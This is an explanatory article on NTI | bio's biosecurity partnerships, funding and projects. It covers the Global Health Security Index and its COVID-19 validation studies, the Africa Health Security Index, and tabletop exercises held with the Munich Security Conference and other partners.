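# How NTI | bio works with Johns Hopkins and other biosecurity organizations

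## What NTI | bio is and who its partners are

NTI | bio, formally called Global Biological Policy and Programs, is the biosecurity program of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, DC, that works to reduce nuclear, biological and emerging-technology threats. It is a small policy team with no authority over others. Its head, Jake Jordan, said in an interview with NTI (2026), "We don't run a lab, and we don't serve as regulators." The team brings people together, writes studies, and designs tools and rules in the hope that companies, funders and governments will adopt them. Most of its larger projects therefore involve outside partners.

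NTI | bio uses "biosecurity" broadly to mean preventing outbreaks of dangerous disease and limiting the damage when prevention fails. NTI describes the threats as natural, accidental or deliberate, such as a virus that passes from animals to people, a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory, or an attack. A country needs much the same hospitals, laboratories and disease surveillance for all three, and the cause may be unknown in the first days of an outbreak. Prevention differs by threat, since watching livestock markets does not stop an attacker from ordering DNA. Specialists also use "biosecurity" more narrowly to mean keeping pathogens and know-how away from people who would misuse them, and call the prevention of accidents "biosafety". When the two words appear together, "biosecurity" has this narrower meaning.

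Much of the program's work concerns dual-use research, which is research done for good ends whose results could also cause harm. For example, an experiment on what makes a flu virus spread more easily might help vaccine makers, but it might also help someone with harmful aims. NTI's involvement goes back to 2004, when it paid for *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a study by the US National Academies. The study named seven categories of "experiments of concern" that deserve careful review before they begin. NTI later credited it with leading the US government to change its oversight of federally funded dual-use research and to create a biosecurity advisory board. Jordan (2026), writing for NTI, says only that the study "informed" federal oversight. That wording is probably safer, because the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's research also helped provoke the government's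 examination of dual-use research, according to the center's *Our History*.

### How the program grew

Former US senator Sam Nunn and philanthropist Ted Turner founded NTI in 2001, and its plans included biology from the start. Margaret Hamburg, the founding vice president and senior scientist, later ran the US Food and Drug Administration. In its early years NTI helped create disease surveillance networks in the Middle East, Southern Africa and Southeast Asia, and an emergency outbreak fund at the World Health Organization (WHO).

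The program grew in 2017. Elizabeth Cameron, who had worked on global health security and biodefense at the White House, arrived in March to lead it. In October, the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker whose founding partner was the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, awarded it $6 million over three years. According to *Nuclear Threat Initiative*, Open Philanthropy's write-up of the grant, about $2.1 million was for staff, $2.65 million for direct project costs, $750,000 for ideas that had yet to come up, and about $500,000 for overhead.

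Open Philanthropy gave three main reasons for the grant: NTI's record of making progress with foreign governments on nuclear security, confidence in Cameron, and NTI's apparent openness to work on preventing global catastrophic risks. Those risks were Open Philanthropy's chief interest, but it expected only a "moderate level of engagement" with them from NTI. Its main doubt was whether NTI could hire fast enough to carry out everything it had planned. It also thought NTI was unlikely to find much other general support for the program, which suggests the grant was closer to core funding for NTI | bio than a supplement.

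The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation gave $250,000 solely to speed up plans for the Global Health Security Index (GHS Index), which scores 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. NTI announced this grant together with the larger one. Open Philanthropy and the Robertson Foundation had already supported work on a framework for the index.

Open Philanthropy continued to fund NTI | bio after its first grant. NTI announced a further $1.9 million for work on catastrophic biological risks. In 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended $8 million over three years, and in May of that year it added $500,000 for work on COVID-19. It recommended another $1.25 million in 2021. Its largest grant after 2020 was $7,831,500 over three years, made in 2023 to safeguard gene synthesis, strengthen the rules against biological weapons and build up the field. With the first grant, these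 come to about $25.5 million.

Jaime Yassif, who investigated the 2017 grant as an Open Philanthropy officer, joined NTI in 2019 to carry out projects under the $1.9 million grant. She later became head of the program, as NTI announced in *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs*, and stepped down at the end of 2025. At Open Philanthropy she had recommended and managed roughly $40 million in biosecurity grants, according to NTI's *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*. Those grants supported the GHS Index and Clade X, a Johns Hopkins tabletop exercise (a discussion in which senior people respond, stage by stage, to a fictional crisis).

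The Johns Hopkins center has drawn heavily on the same funder, Open Philanthropy, receiving over $40 million by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it looked for organizations that shared some of its priorities. When NTI | bio and Johns Hopkins agree about what matters, it may be partly because the same grantmaker chose them both.

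### Money, leadership and work today

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and is still an NTI donor. NTI | bio spent $4,848,646 of NTI's $23.2 million in 2025, or 21%, according to NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026). That was the largest line in the budget, although NTI's two main nuclear programs together spent more.

Individuals supplied 47% of NTI's income that year, foundations 31%, corporations 19% and governments 3%. NTI takes no money from the US government but accepts it from others, and its donors include the Canadian and British foreign ministries. These shares are for NTI as a whole, so they don't show how much the biology program still depends on Coefficient Giving. As a rough guess, if NTI spread the 2023 grant evenly over three years, the grant would have covered a little over half of what NTI | bio spent in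 2025.

Christine Wormuth, a former US Secretary of the Army, became NTI's president and chief executive on November 17, 2025, according to NTI. She succeeded Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary. Jordan took over NTI | bio in March 2026. He is a chemical engineer who spent much of his career supporting DARPA, the US military's research agency. NTI noted on his return that he had launched and led its initiative on biotechnology risks from 2018 to 2020. Global Health Hub Germany's notice advertising his post, *Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs*, described a team of nine people and listed fundraising among the duties.

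NTI also has a link to the DNA synthesis industry through a board member, Emily Leproust, who runs Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order. NTI | bio promotes DNA synthesis screening, in which such companies check who their customers are and what they are ordering.

Jordan sorts the current work by where the danger comes from. For natural outbreaks he points to the Africa Health Security Index (AHS Index), a 2026 assessment of 54 countries. For misuse by groups or individuals, the main project is the AIxBio Global Forum, which brings AI developers, biologists and security experts together. (AIxBio is the field's shorthand for the meeting of artificial intelligence and the life sciences.)

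The third concern is biological weapons programs run by states. NTI | bio works on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned these weapons since 1975. Its next review conference is in 2027. In August 2025 the team gave treaty members proposals for how to show that they comply. It has also begun a pilot project that uses AI to search public information for signs of illicit weapons work.

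The same year, NTI | bio led an American delegation to China for its dialogue with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, the first round held in person since 2018. The two sides issued a joint statement that called for mandatory DNA synthesis screening, among other measures. Some of NTI | bio's work fits Jordan's scheme less neatly, such as persuading research funders to review the risks of the research they fund and running a yearly competition for young biosecurity specialists.

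### The partners

| Partner | What it is | What it can do that NTI cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | A research and policy center in a university's school of public health | Run academic research and teaching with its own faculty |
| Pandemic Center, Brown University | A younger center, also in a school of public health | Follow outbreaks week by week with its own analysts |
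| iGEM | An international student competition in synthetic biology, the engineering of living things | Reach future bioengineers during their first projects and make safety a condition of entry |
| Munich Security Conference | A yearly meeting of political and military leaders | Gather ministers and security officials in one place |
| CEPI (Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations) | An international funder of vaccine development | Attach safety and security conditions to its research money |
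| WHO | The United Nations' health agency, which answers to its member states | Negotiate health rules with governments and review a country's preparedness at its invitation |
| Frontier Model Forum | An industry body of large AI developers | Get competing companies to share information about risks from their own models |

The Johns Hopkins Center is the partner whose work most resembles NTI | bio's. D.A. Henderson founded it in 1998, and by its own account it was the first nongovernmental organization to study how vulnerable American civilians were to biological weapons. It launched the field's first peer-reviewed journal, now called *Health Security*. It also runs tabletop exercises, a fellowship for rising specialists and biosecurity dialogues with India and Southeast Asia, while NTI | bio has an exercise series, a competition for young specialists and a dialogue with China. The two work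 as partners despite this overlap, though they presumably compete for some grants.

Brown's center grew partly out of these two organizations. Its founding director, Jennifer Nuzzo, came from the Johns Hopkins Center, and Cameron, who had led NTI | bio, was a senior advisor when the center opened in October 2022 (Brown University School of Public Health, 2022). Nuzzo says its mission covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, the same range as NTI's. Its distinctive product is a weekly outbreak report with nearly 13,000 subscribers in 169 countries, according to Ocean State Stories' *Center's Tracking Report brings vital information to readers everywhere*.

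iGEM offers numbers and youth. More than 400 teams took part in its 2025 event in Paris, 18 of them Canadian, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *The International Genetically Engineered Machines (iGEM)* (2026). The thirteen members of one current team, in the University of Oxford's *Student story* (2026), come from a range of subjects and years of study. Many entrants are thus still undergraduates, whom a policy institute in Washington would struggle to reach. Munich draws the opposite crowd. When WHRO (2026) carried an interview with Wormuth from that February's conference, the subject was nuclear weapons and the setting was a gathering of national security leaders. For a biosecurity program, the attraction is an audience that would not normally attend a meeting about disease.

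CEPI and WHO have ways to influence others that NTI lacks. A scientist who wants CEPI's funding has a reason to accept its terms. WHO has the standing to run the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review of preparedness that a country carries out with outside experts. That standing also constrains WHO, which must keep its member states' support, whereas NTI can publish a low score without anyone's permission.

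The Frontier Model Forum was founded in 2023. Its *Our mission* includes biological threats among the dangers it focuses on, and its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists work on AI and biology as one of four workstreams. Its *Membership* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum can therefore draw on these companies' technical knowledge, but it depends on the support of the industry whose risks it studies.

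### Four kinds of relation

The word "partner" covers relationships that differ greatly in who does the work and who is responsible for it. Most fall into four kinds.

*Joint ownership of a product* means that two or more organizations make it together, put their names on it and share responsibility for its contents. NTI developed the GHS Index this way with the Johns Hopkins Center and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research business. The university partner has since changed. Brown University now describes Nuzzo as co-leading the index with colleagues from NTI and Economist Impact.

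*Founding a body and letting it go* means that NTI designs an organization, finds support for it and then gives up control. NTI did this with IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which it set up as an independent body in 2024. *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc*, Impala's profile of NTI's programs, describes IBBIS as "incubated by NTI". IBBIS now distributes a DNA synthesis screening tool that came out of NTI's biotechnology initiative. NTI can still take credit for the tool's origin, but the tool's success now depends mostly on IBBIS.

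*Convening* is a looser way of working together. NTI picks a subject, invites people to discuss it and writes up their conclusions, but participants don't have to act on them. At the 2025 Munich Security Conference, NTI | bio led senior policymakers, technologists and security experts through a fictional pandemic that an extremist group had engineered with the help of AI. Such an event can change participants' views, but their attendance is weak evidence that it did.

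Organizations do *parallel work* when they tackle the same problem separately, without a shared product. NTI has argued for managed access to biological AI tools, so that only vetted users could use them, with stricter vetting where the risk is higher. Other experts have called for safeguards on the biological data that developers use to build such tools. These efforts are parallel work, although NTI has welcomed the experts' calls as momentum for its own idea.

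One partner can fill more than one of these roles. CEPI and NTI together launched the Bio Funders Compact, a set of commitments to review the risks of research before funding it. The text is a joint product, but each funder that signs has to apply it to its own grants. CEPI was also a convener at Munich in 2025, where it held a roundtable with NTI | bio and Brown's center that produced a call for fairer leadership in biosecurity, with more say for young people and the Global South.

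## Ranking countries' preparedness with Johns Hopkins, Brown and the WHO

The GHS Index is the main joint product of NTI | bio and the Johns Hopkins Center. NTI had already published an index of how well countries secure their nuclear materials, and it wanted a similar one for disease. It brought in the Johns Hopkins Center and the Economist Intelligence Unit and began with a pilot. NTI announced $476,859 from Open Philanthropy and another grant from the Robertson Foundation to pay for a framework that set out what to measure and how to score it. Experts from 12 countries helped write the framework, and the team tested it on a few countries. Open Philanthropy then gave $3.56 million for the full index, according to NTI.

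Elizabeth Cameron led the project for NTI, Jennifer Nuzzo for the Johns Hopkins Center and Leo Abruzzese for the Economist Intelligence Unit. NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center helped shape the framework and published the results. The Economist's research arm, which later worked on the project as Economist Impact and then Economist Enterprise, researched and scored the countries. An international panel of experts advised the team, meeting in London in April 2017 and April 2019 and online in 2020 and 2021. The first edition, NTI's *Global Health Security Index* (2019), came out in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 spread around the world.

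### How the Index works

The second edition, from December 2021, has six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability and public confidence in government. The categories contain 37 indicators and 171 questions. Most questions have a yes-or-no answer. Others use a graded scale or a quantity, such as the number of veterinarians per 100,000 people. Economist Impact's *GHS Index Methodology* (2021) gives the formula that puts them all on the same scale:

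score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

A country that gets 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 for the risk of social unrest scores 75 out of 100. The analysts average the question scores to get a score for each indicator, then average the indicator scores to get a score for each category. The six categories count equally toward the total.

For the 2019 edition, the team used weights from its expert panel, which gave less importance to health systems and the risk environment. Both turned out to matter a great deal in the pandemic. In 2021, the team decided that nobody yet knew which factors mattered most, so it weighted them all equally for the first time. Readers can change the weights in a spreadsheet on the Index's website.

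The analysts used only public sources, such as laws, government websites and news reports. Economist Impact, which made this choice with NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center, says it spares officials another round of paperwork and gives governments a reason to publish what they have. But a country can lose points for secrecy or a poor website. For example, some governments keep their biosecurity rules private because they consider them sensitive, and the analysts then score those countries too low. The analysts also can't learn much from public documents about how quickly a government acts once it has found an outbreak.

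Before publication, Economist Impact sent its preliminary answers to all 195 governments through their embassies and UN missions. Only 19 replied, among them Canada, Australia, Rwanda and Sierra Leone. Most governments, including those of all the largest countries by population, therefore gave no feedback on the accuracy of the answers about them.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *2021 global health security index finds all countries remain dangerously unprepared* (2021) gives the average score in 2021 as 38.9 out of 100. That was just 0.1 above the 2019 average, according to the GHS Index's *Global preparedness*, even though many countries had set up laboratories and hired contact tracers in the meantime. The United States came first in both editions.

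### The WHO's Joint External Evaluation

The framework of NTI's GHS Index draws on the Joint External Evaluation, a measure of preparedness that the WHO first published in 2016, before the index existed. WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool* (2022), the third edition, describes the process. A country volunteers and first evaluates itself in 19 technical areas. A team of international experts then studies the self-evaluation, visits the country and discusses each score with local officials until they agree. The WHO publishes the final report, and a country should repeat the evaluation every four to five years.

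| | GHS Index | Joint External Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Analysts at the Economist's research arm | The country and visiting experts, by consensus |
| Evidence | Public sources only | Self-evaluation, documents, meetings and site visits |
| Consent | None needed, though governments may comment | The country must volunteer |
| Scores | 0 to 100 overall and by category | 1 to 5 on each indicator |
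| Ranking | Yes | No |

The two methods differ most clearly on topics such as oversight of dual-use research, which has its own indicator in the GHS Index. According to the Africa Health Security Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026), analysts look for an assessment of whether such research is under way in the country, a law that requires oversight, an agency in charge, and a law that requires DNA synthesis screening. In 2021, 94% of countries had no oversight measures for this research.

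The Joint External Evaluation has no separate technical area for dual-use research. The closest of its 19 areas is "biosafety and biosecurity". The Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of countries working on preparedness, lists that area's indicators in *APP3 Key Messages & FAQs*. The first concerns whether a country has a government-wide system for both. A country's handling of dual-use research would therefore be one part of a broader discussion about its laboratories.

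The Index's analysts can't give a country credit for an unpublished policy that makes laboratories review risky experiments, whereas a visiting team can read the policy and ask scientists whether they follow it. The analysts would give a country points for having a good law even if it had no money to enforce it. Under the WHO's rules, a capacity without secure funding can't rise above level 3 of 5. The WHO's method is better for finding out what really happens, at least where the government is candid, but the Index also covers governments that would never invite a team.

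Dual-use oversight is also worth only about 2.8 points out of 100 in a country's overall Index score, because it is one of six indicators in one of six categories. A country could ignore the subject completely and still rank near the top. That penalty is rather small given how concerned NTI is about deliberate misuse, and it's a good reason to look at the indicator scores instead of the ranking.

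NTI's and the WHO's assessments differ in design, but NTI uses the WHO's results as well as its own. Its fact sheet *WHO Data Demonstrates Weaknesses in Biosecurity and Biosafety Systems Worldwide* draws on the WHO's Joint External Evaluations, and the Index's analysts consult completed evaluation reports when they score countries. Countries also earn points in the Index for publishing their evaluations.

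### Did high scores help against COVID-19?

The United States had the highest score on the Index in 2019, 83.5, but fared badly in the pandemic. Researchers soon began to check whether this was an exception. Most of their published tests found that higher scores did not predict better outcomes, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, and several found that higher-scoring countries had more deaths.

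Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, tested both tools. They first looked at how quickly countries detected the virus, using the 26 that had reported cases imported from China by February 20, 2020. The amount of air travel from affected Chinese cities explained most of the differences in timing, and the Index score added very little. They then compared scores with reported deaths per million people up to July 1, 2020. The correlation was 0.31 for the Index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, so countries with higher scores tended to have somewhat more deaths. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise in perfect step, and −1 that one falls as the other rises.)

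Age explained much of this, because rich countries tend to have both high scores and old populations. In a model with several factors, each additional percentage point of people aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10% higher, while neither preparedness score made a significant difference. The WHO's tool did no better than NTI's, which suggests that the problem wasn't simply the Index's reliance on public documents.

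These results covered only the first six months of the pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and the United Kingdom for longer. Early on, the correlation between Index scores and deaths per person was 0.52, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so countries with higher scores now tended to have fewer deaths. This is a small group of fairly similar countries, but it shows how much the result can depend on the end date researchers choose.

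Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues made the most ambitious defense of the index in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (*BMJ Global Health*, 2023). They covered 183 countries and tried to correct two distortions.

The first distortion was under-reporting. A country that tests few people and records few causes of death will appear to have had a mild pandemic. Ledesma and colleagues therefore used excess deaths, which are all deaths in 2020 and 2021 minus the number that would normally have occurred. They took their estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington.

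To correct for age, they worked out how many people would have died in each country if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. They then divided the country's excess deaths by that number:

comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected at US rates for each age group

In an invented example, a country has 10 million younger people and 1 million older people, and the US death rates are 0.05% for the young and 1% for the old. At those rates, the country would have 5,000 + 10,000 = 15,000 deaths. If it had 30,000 excess deaths, its ratio would be 2, meaning twice as many deaths as expected for its age structure.

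Before the age correction, the Index had a weak positive correlation (0.11) with excess deaths, which could easily have been chance. After the correction, it was −0.39, so higher scores went with fewer deaths. Allowing for national income, a country with 5 more points on the Index had a mortality ratio 0.21 lower on average, a meaningful difference given the population-weighted average of 1.79. But a correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries.

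The risk environment category had by far the strongest link to mortality, at −0.59, and within it the link was especially strong for government effectiveness. The health system category had no clear link once the researchers allowed for income and for the number of statistical tests they had run. The United States fits this pattern. It ranked first overall in 2021 but 31st for risk environment, as Devex's *2021 GHS index finds world dangerously unprepared for future pandemics* reported, and 62 countries had lower mortality ratios. The part of the Index that best tracked deaths thus measures how well a country is governed in general, which a health ministry can do little about.

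A more serious problem with the result is that the link between the overall score and mortality disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's estimates with those of the WHO or *The Economist*. Only the risk environment was still linked to mortality. The three sets of estimates differ most for countries with low Index scores, where IHME's figures are generally two to three times the WHO's. All three groups use statistical models to estimate unrecorded deaths.

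Ledesma and colleagues think that the WHO and *The Economist* rely too heavily on reported deaths, and they cite a study in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. They may be right. But IHME had to estimate deaths in almost all of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia from other characteristics of each country. If some of those characteristics are associated with poor preparedness, the model could have produced part of the correlation by itself. Much of the dispute is about how many deaths went uncounted in poor countries, which better analysis of the Index can't settle.

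Three of the study's eight authors worked at NTI, two worked at the Gates Foundation, which had helped fund the Index, and one was Nuzzo. The paper was peer-reviewed, discloses these affiliations and reports the unfavorable results in full. But its claim that preparedness is "effective in reducing mortality" is stronger than a correlation between countries can support. The summary on the GHS Index website omits the results based on the other two sets of estimates.

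In an independent briefing, New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre reports that higher Index scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality in places that aren't islands, but that there was no meaningful relationship for islands. One likely reason is that some islands kept the virus out by closing their borders, an ability the Index measures poorly.

Economist Impact reasonably tells readers not to treat the scores as predictions, because political decisions, the type of disease and luck also affect what happens. But NTI and its partners also offer the Index as a guide to where governments and donors should spend money, which makes sense only if the capacities it measures tend to save lives. So far, there is modest evidence that they do and almost no evidence that the ranking predicts outcomes.

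### From Johns Hopkins to Brown

The Johns Hopkins Center left the partnership after two editions of the Index. Brown had replaced it by mid-2023, when Ledesma and colleagues thanked an Index team at NTI, Economist Impact and Brown. Two of the three original project leads, Nuzzo and Cameron, are now at Brown. The partners mention the change in their public descriptions of the Index but don't give a reason for it.

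The third global edition has not appeared. In May 2026 the GHS Index's *About* page stated that NTI, Brown and Economist Impact were developing one, but by July the GHS Index had removed that sentence, again without explanation. In August, NTI's own project page still described the "Index projects" as a current partnership of the same three organizations, and the Index's website still presented the 2021 scores as the latest for the world. The partners have done some of the groundwork. The expert panel reviewed the framework in March 2023, and the team accepted 38 revisions. For countries outside Africa, the Index's latest data are still from 2020 and 2021.

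NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center have also worked together on a smaller scale outside the Index. According to NTI, its speaker Cameron discussed biosecurity at a 2017 synthetic biology conference in Singapore with emerging leaders whom the Johns Hopkins Center had brought there through its own program, using money from Open Philanthropy.

### The Africa Health Security Index

NTI, Brown, Economist Enterprise and the Science for Africa Foundation released the AHS Index on July 22, 2026, with funding from the Gates Foundation. African public health leaders had asked for a version that better reflected the continent's circumstances. The index covers 54 countries with 190 questions, including new ones on climate change and testing wastewater for disease.

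The division of labor is more complex than for the global index. Economist Enterprise collected the data between June 2025 and January 2026, and researchers at the University of Tunis El Manar and the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg checked them. A group of African experts advised on the framework, leading to changes in 21 questions, and leaders of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention reviewed it. According to the Africa Health Security Index's *About the AHS Index*, Brown's staff reviewed and analyzed data, helped write the report and coordinated the partners, while NTI staff helped with analysis, coordination and publicity. Brown and NTI each put themselves first when describing the project. The Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa Health Security Index* calls it Brown's work "in partnership with" NTI and Economist Impact, while the Index's own website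 lists NTI first.

The team made two changes that address old complaints. Universities in Africa now check the data, which is probably more reliable than waiting for governments to reply, since only two African governments did so in 2021. The AHS Index also doesn't rank countries, which brings it closer to the WHO's approach, although it still relies on public sources and doesn't need any government's consent.

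The average score was 41.5 out of 100, up from 32.4 in 2021, and 52 of the 54 countries gained at least one point. Detection and reporting improved most, by 20 points, while the risk environment got slightly worse. *Africa’s Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026), from the Brown University Pandemic Center, takes the 28% rise in scores too literally when it describes the continent as "nearly 30% more prepared". A score of 40 doesn't mean twice the preparedness of a score of 20, and some of the gain may come from governments publishing more about what they already had. The data may also miss much of the effect of recent cuts in American and European aid.

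NTI's *COVID-19* page reports that officials from African embassies and the US government met at NTI on October 7 to discuss how the results could guide spending. The results were weakest in the areas closest to NTI | bio's own concerns, with averages of 14.9 for biosecurity, 18.2 for biosafety and 1.9 for dual-use research. Some countries have improved quickly, such as South Africa, whose biosecurity score rose from 6 to 54 in five years. But laboratories are growing faster than the rules for running them safely. About 76% of the countries now have a national laboratory that undergoes outside quality reviews, up from 58% in 2021.

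Six African countries now have an agency responsible for overseeing dual-use research, compared with none in 2021: Djibouti, Malawi, Mali, Rwanda, Seychelles and Uganda. None of the six has a law requiring that oversight. At least seven African countries have active markets for made-to-order DNA, and no country on the continent requires companies to screen the DNA they sell.

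## Exercises and research safeguards with Munich, CEPI, iGEM and the WHO

The GHS Index and the WHO's evaluations assess countries one at a time, so they show less about what would happen between countries in a crisis, such as who would raise the alarm and who would find out where an outbreak began. NTI | bio has explored these questions in tabletop exercises with the Munich Security Conference. It has also used the exercises to argue for new institutions, with mixed results.

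### Five exercises with the Munich Security Conference

NTI and the conference held an exercise every year from 2019 to 2022 and a fifth in 2025. Participants usually watch short fictional news reports that reveal a crisis in stages, called "moves". After each move they discuss what they would do, knowing only what real leaders would know at that point.

| Year | Fictional crisis | Main subjects |
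|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A deliberate biological attack | Coordination between health, security and aid organizations |
| 2020 | A leak from a state's secret weapons laboratory | Tracing the source and deterring states |
| 2021 | A terrorist attack with monkeypox | Early warning, early action and oversight of research |
| 2022 | An attack on cattle that spreads to people | Tracing the source, supply chains and cyberattacks |
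| 2025 | An attack by extremists using AI | Safeguards for biological AI tools |

People cause the outbreak in all five scenarios, although NTI | bio also works on natural epidemics. Human-caused outbreaks suit an audience of security officials and match the program's view of the worst dangers. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023) argue in NTI's *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* that an engineered pathogen is more likely than a natural one to cause a global catastrophe.

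NTI does most of the work on the exercises. For the 2025 exercise, it developed the scenario and wrote the report with outside consultants, while one company helped produce the videos and Deloitte modeled the spread of the disease. Open Philanthropy paid for the exercise, as it had in 2020 and 2021. The Munich Security Conference co-hosted, and its former chairman, Wolfgang Ischinger, led the discussion with NTI's Ernest Moniz. The conference also attracts senior guests, who in 2021 included the heads of the Chinese and African disease control agencies and of the WHO's emergencies program.

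The exercise that NTI counts as the first in the joint series had more organizers. The Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security's *Tabletop Exercise on the International Response to Deliberate Biological Events* lists NTI, the Center for Global Development and Talus Analytics as collaborators, and places the event "in advance of" the conference. *A Spreading Plague* (Cameron, Katz and colleagues, 2019) reported major gaps in coordination, information sharing, financing and attribution (working out who was responsible).

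### The monkeypox exercise and the false claims

The 2021 exercise took place online on March 17 with 19 participants. *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* (Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac, 2021) describes the scenario, in which an unusual strain of monkeypox appears in the fictional country of Brinia. Some governments act early and others don't, with very different results. Participants don't learn until the third move that terrorists had infiltrated a civilian laboratory with weak oversight. The pandemic ends with about 3.2 billion cases and 271 million deaths.

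NTI proposed that governments agree in advance on "triggers", events that would set off a response before deaths began to mount. It wrote this and the report's four other recommendations after the exercise and didn't ask the participants to endorse them. Three of the five included projects that NTI was already pursuing: a way to trace outbreaks of unknown origin, a new organization to reduce the risks of biotechnology, and an international fund for preparedness. The exercise therefore served partly to build support for existing plans.

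NTI had dated the fictional attack May 15, 2022. That month, real monkeypox (mpox) began to spread in countries where it was normally rare, and social media users presented NTI's report as proof that someone had planned the outbreak. By May 23, people had shared links to the exercise more than 30,000 times, according to Tech Policy Press. The Russian state outlet RT helped spread the claims, and the American broadcaster Glenn Beck featured the exercise on his show.

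NTI published a reply on May 24 calling the timing "purely a coincidence" (HKBU Fact Check, 2022). Its expert advisers had suggested several pathogens, and it chose monkeypox partly because a virus unlike the one behind COVID-19 would raise new problems for participants to discuss. The danger was also well known, because an outbreak had been under way in Nigeria since 2017 and Britain and the United States had found cases in 2021. NTI added that there was no compelling evidence that anyone had engineered the real virus, which it expected to be much less deadly than the fictional one.

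Independent fact-checkers, including Full Fact (*Monkeypox simulation event doesn't mean outbreak was planned*) and the German broadcaster DW, agreed that the exercise was not evidence of a plot. NTI still sets its scenarios in the near future. The outbreak in its 2025 exercise begins in July 2026, but the virus is invented, which makes another such coincidence less likely.

### The AI exercise of 2025

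The extremists in the 2025 scenario pose as a biotechnology start-up while they engineer their virus. More than 850 million people fall ill and 60 million die. These figures come from a model that relies on many assumptions, so they aren't a forecast. Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, drew six findings from the discussion among the 14 participants:

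1. Such an attack is plausible enough to justify action soon.
2. AI is making biological weapons easier to develop and potentially more harmful.
3. Existing security arrangements aren't equipped for the threat, but there are many points at which to intervene.
4. Developers of biological AI models can take the lead on safeguards.
5. Countries need an official international forum on these risks.
6. Safeguards shouldn't unduly restrict useful science.

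The report makes four recommendations. Governments, companies and philanthropies should fund research on safeguards, and governments should set up AI safety institutes that also cover biology. International partners should share good practices through a global platform, for which the report suggests NTI's own AIxBio Global Forum. Finally, scientists and security agencies should use AI for defense, for example to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines.

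The findings are the opinions of a small, invited group. Two of the 14 participants worked for Twist Bioscience, and several participants cited the DNA synthesis industry as a model of self-regulation. Participants also disagreed more than the list of findings suggests. Some thought that attackers would still struggle to get the materials and practical skills they needed, whatever help AI gave them.

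They disagreed about remedies too. Managed access to AI tools was the most popular, while controls on the data used to train them had the least support. Most participants wanted to reject data controls or explore them only in very limited cases, because so much biological data is already public. But they said little about data that is still private or not yet produced, which would be more practical to control.

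At the 2026 conference, NTI | bio hosted a roundtable on the Biological Weapons Convention. According to NTI, participants discussed how the treaty's need for consensus and its limited institutional support hold back reform, and whether AI could help verify that states comply.

### Exercises by Johns Hopkins and CEPI

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran Event 201 in New York on October 18, 2019, with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. The center announced in *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019) that anyone could watch the livestream. NTI held its 2020 exercise under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. A livestream reaches far more people, but officials can probably speak more frankly in private.

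Event 201 led to seven recommendations about cooperation between governments and business, while NTI's exercises have put more weight on international institutions and the oversight of research. Event 201 also attracted conspiracy theories, because its scenario was a coronavirus pandemic and COVID-19 appeared soon afterwards. In January 2020, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) explained that the exercise had not been a prediction. RT and Beck also covered Event 201, so holding it in public evidently didn't protect the center from suspicion.

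CEPI held its own simulation at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, a year before NTI's exercise on AI. FP Analytics (2024), the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, produced the simulation, "Fighting 'Smart' Pandemics", with CEPI and the conference. According to the Brown University Pandemic Center (2024), two of its leaders, Elizabeth Cameron and Wilmot James, advised on it. CEPI also signed its first partnership agreement with the conference, which therefore works with both CEPI and NTI on biosecurity.

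The simulation supported CEPI's "100 Days Mission", its goal of producing a vaccine within 100 days of a new viral threat emerging. In *Bringing the 100 Days Mission to the Munich Security Conference*, Hebbeler lists the simulation's main lessons as the need for closer partnerships on using AI to detect diseases and design vaccines, better safety standards for researchers, and steady investment. NTI's exercise focused more on preventing misuse of AI, but both organizations want the benefits of AI and safeguards against its misuse.

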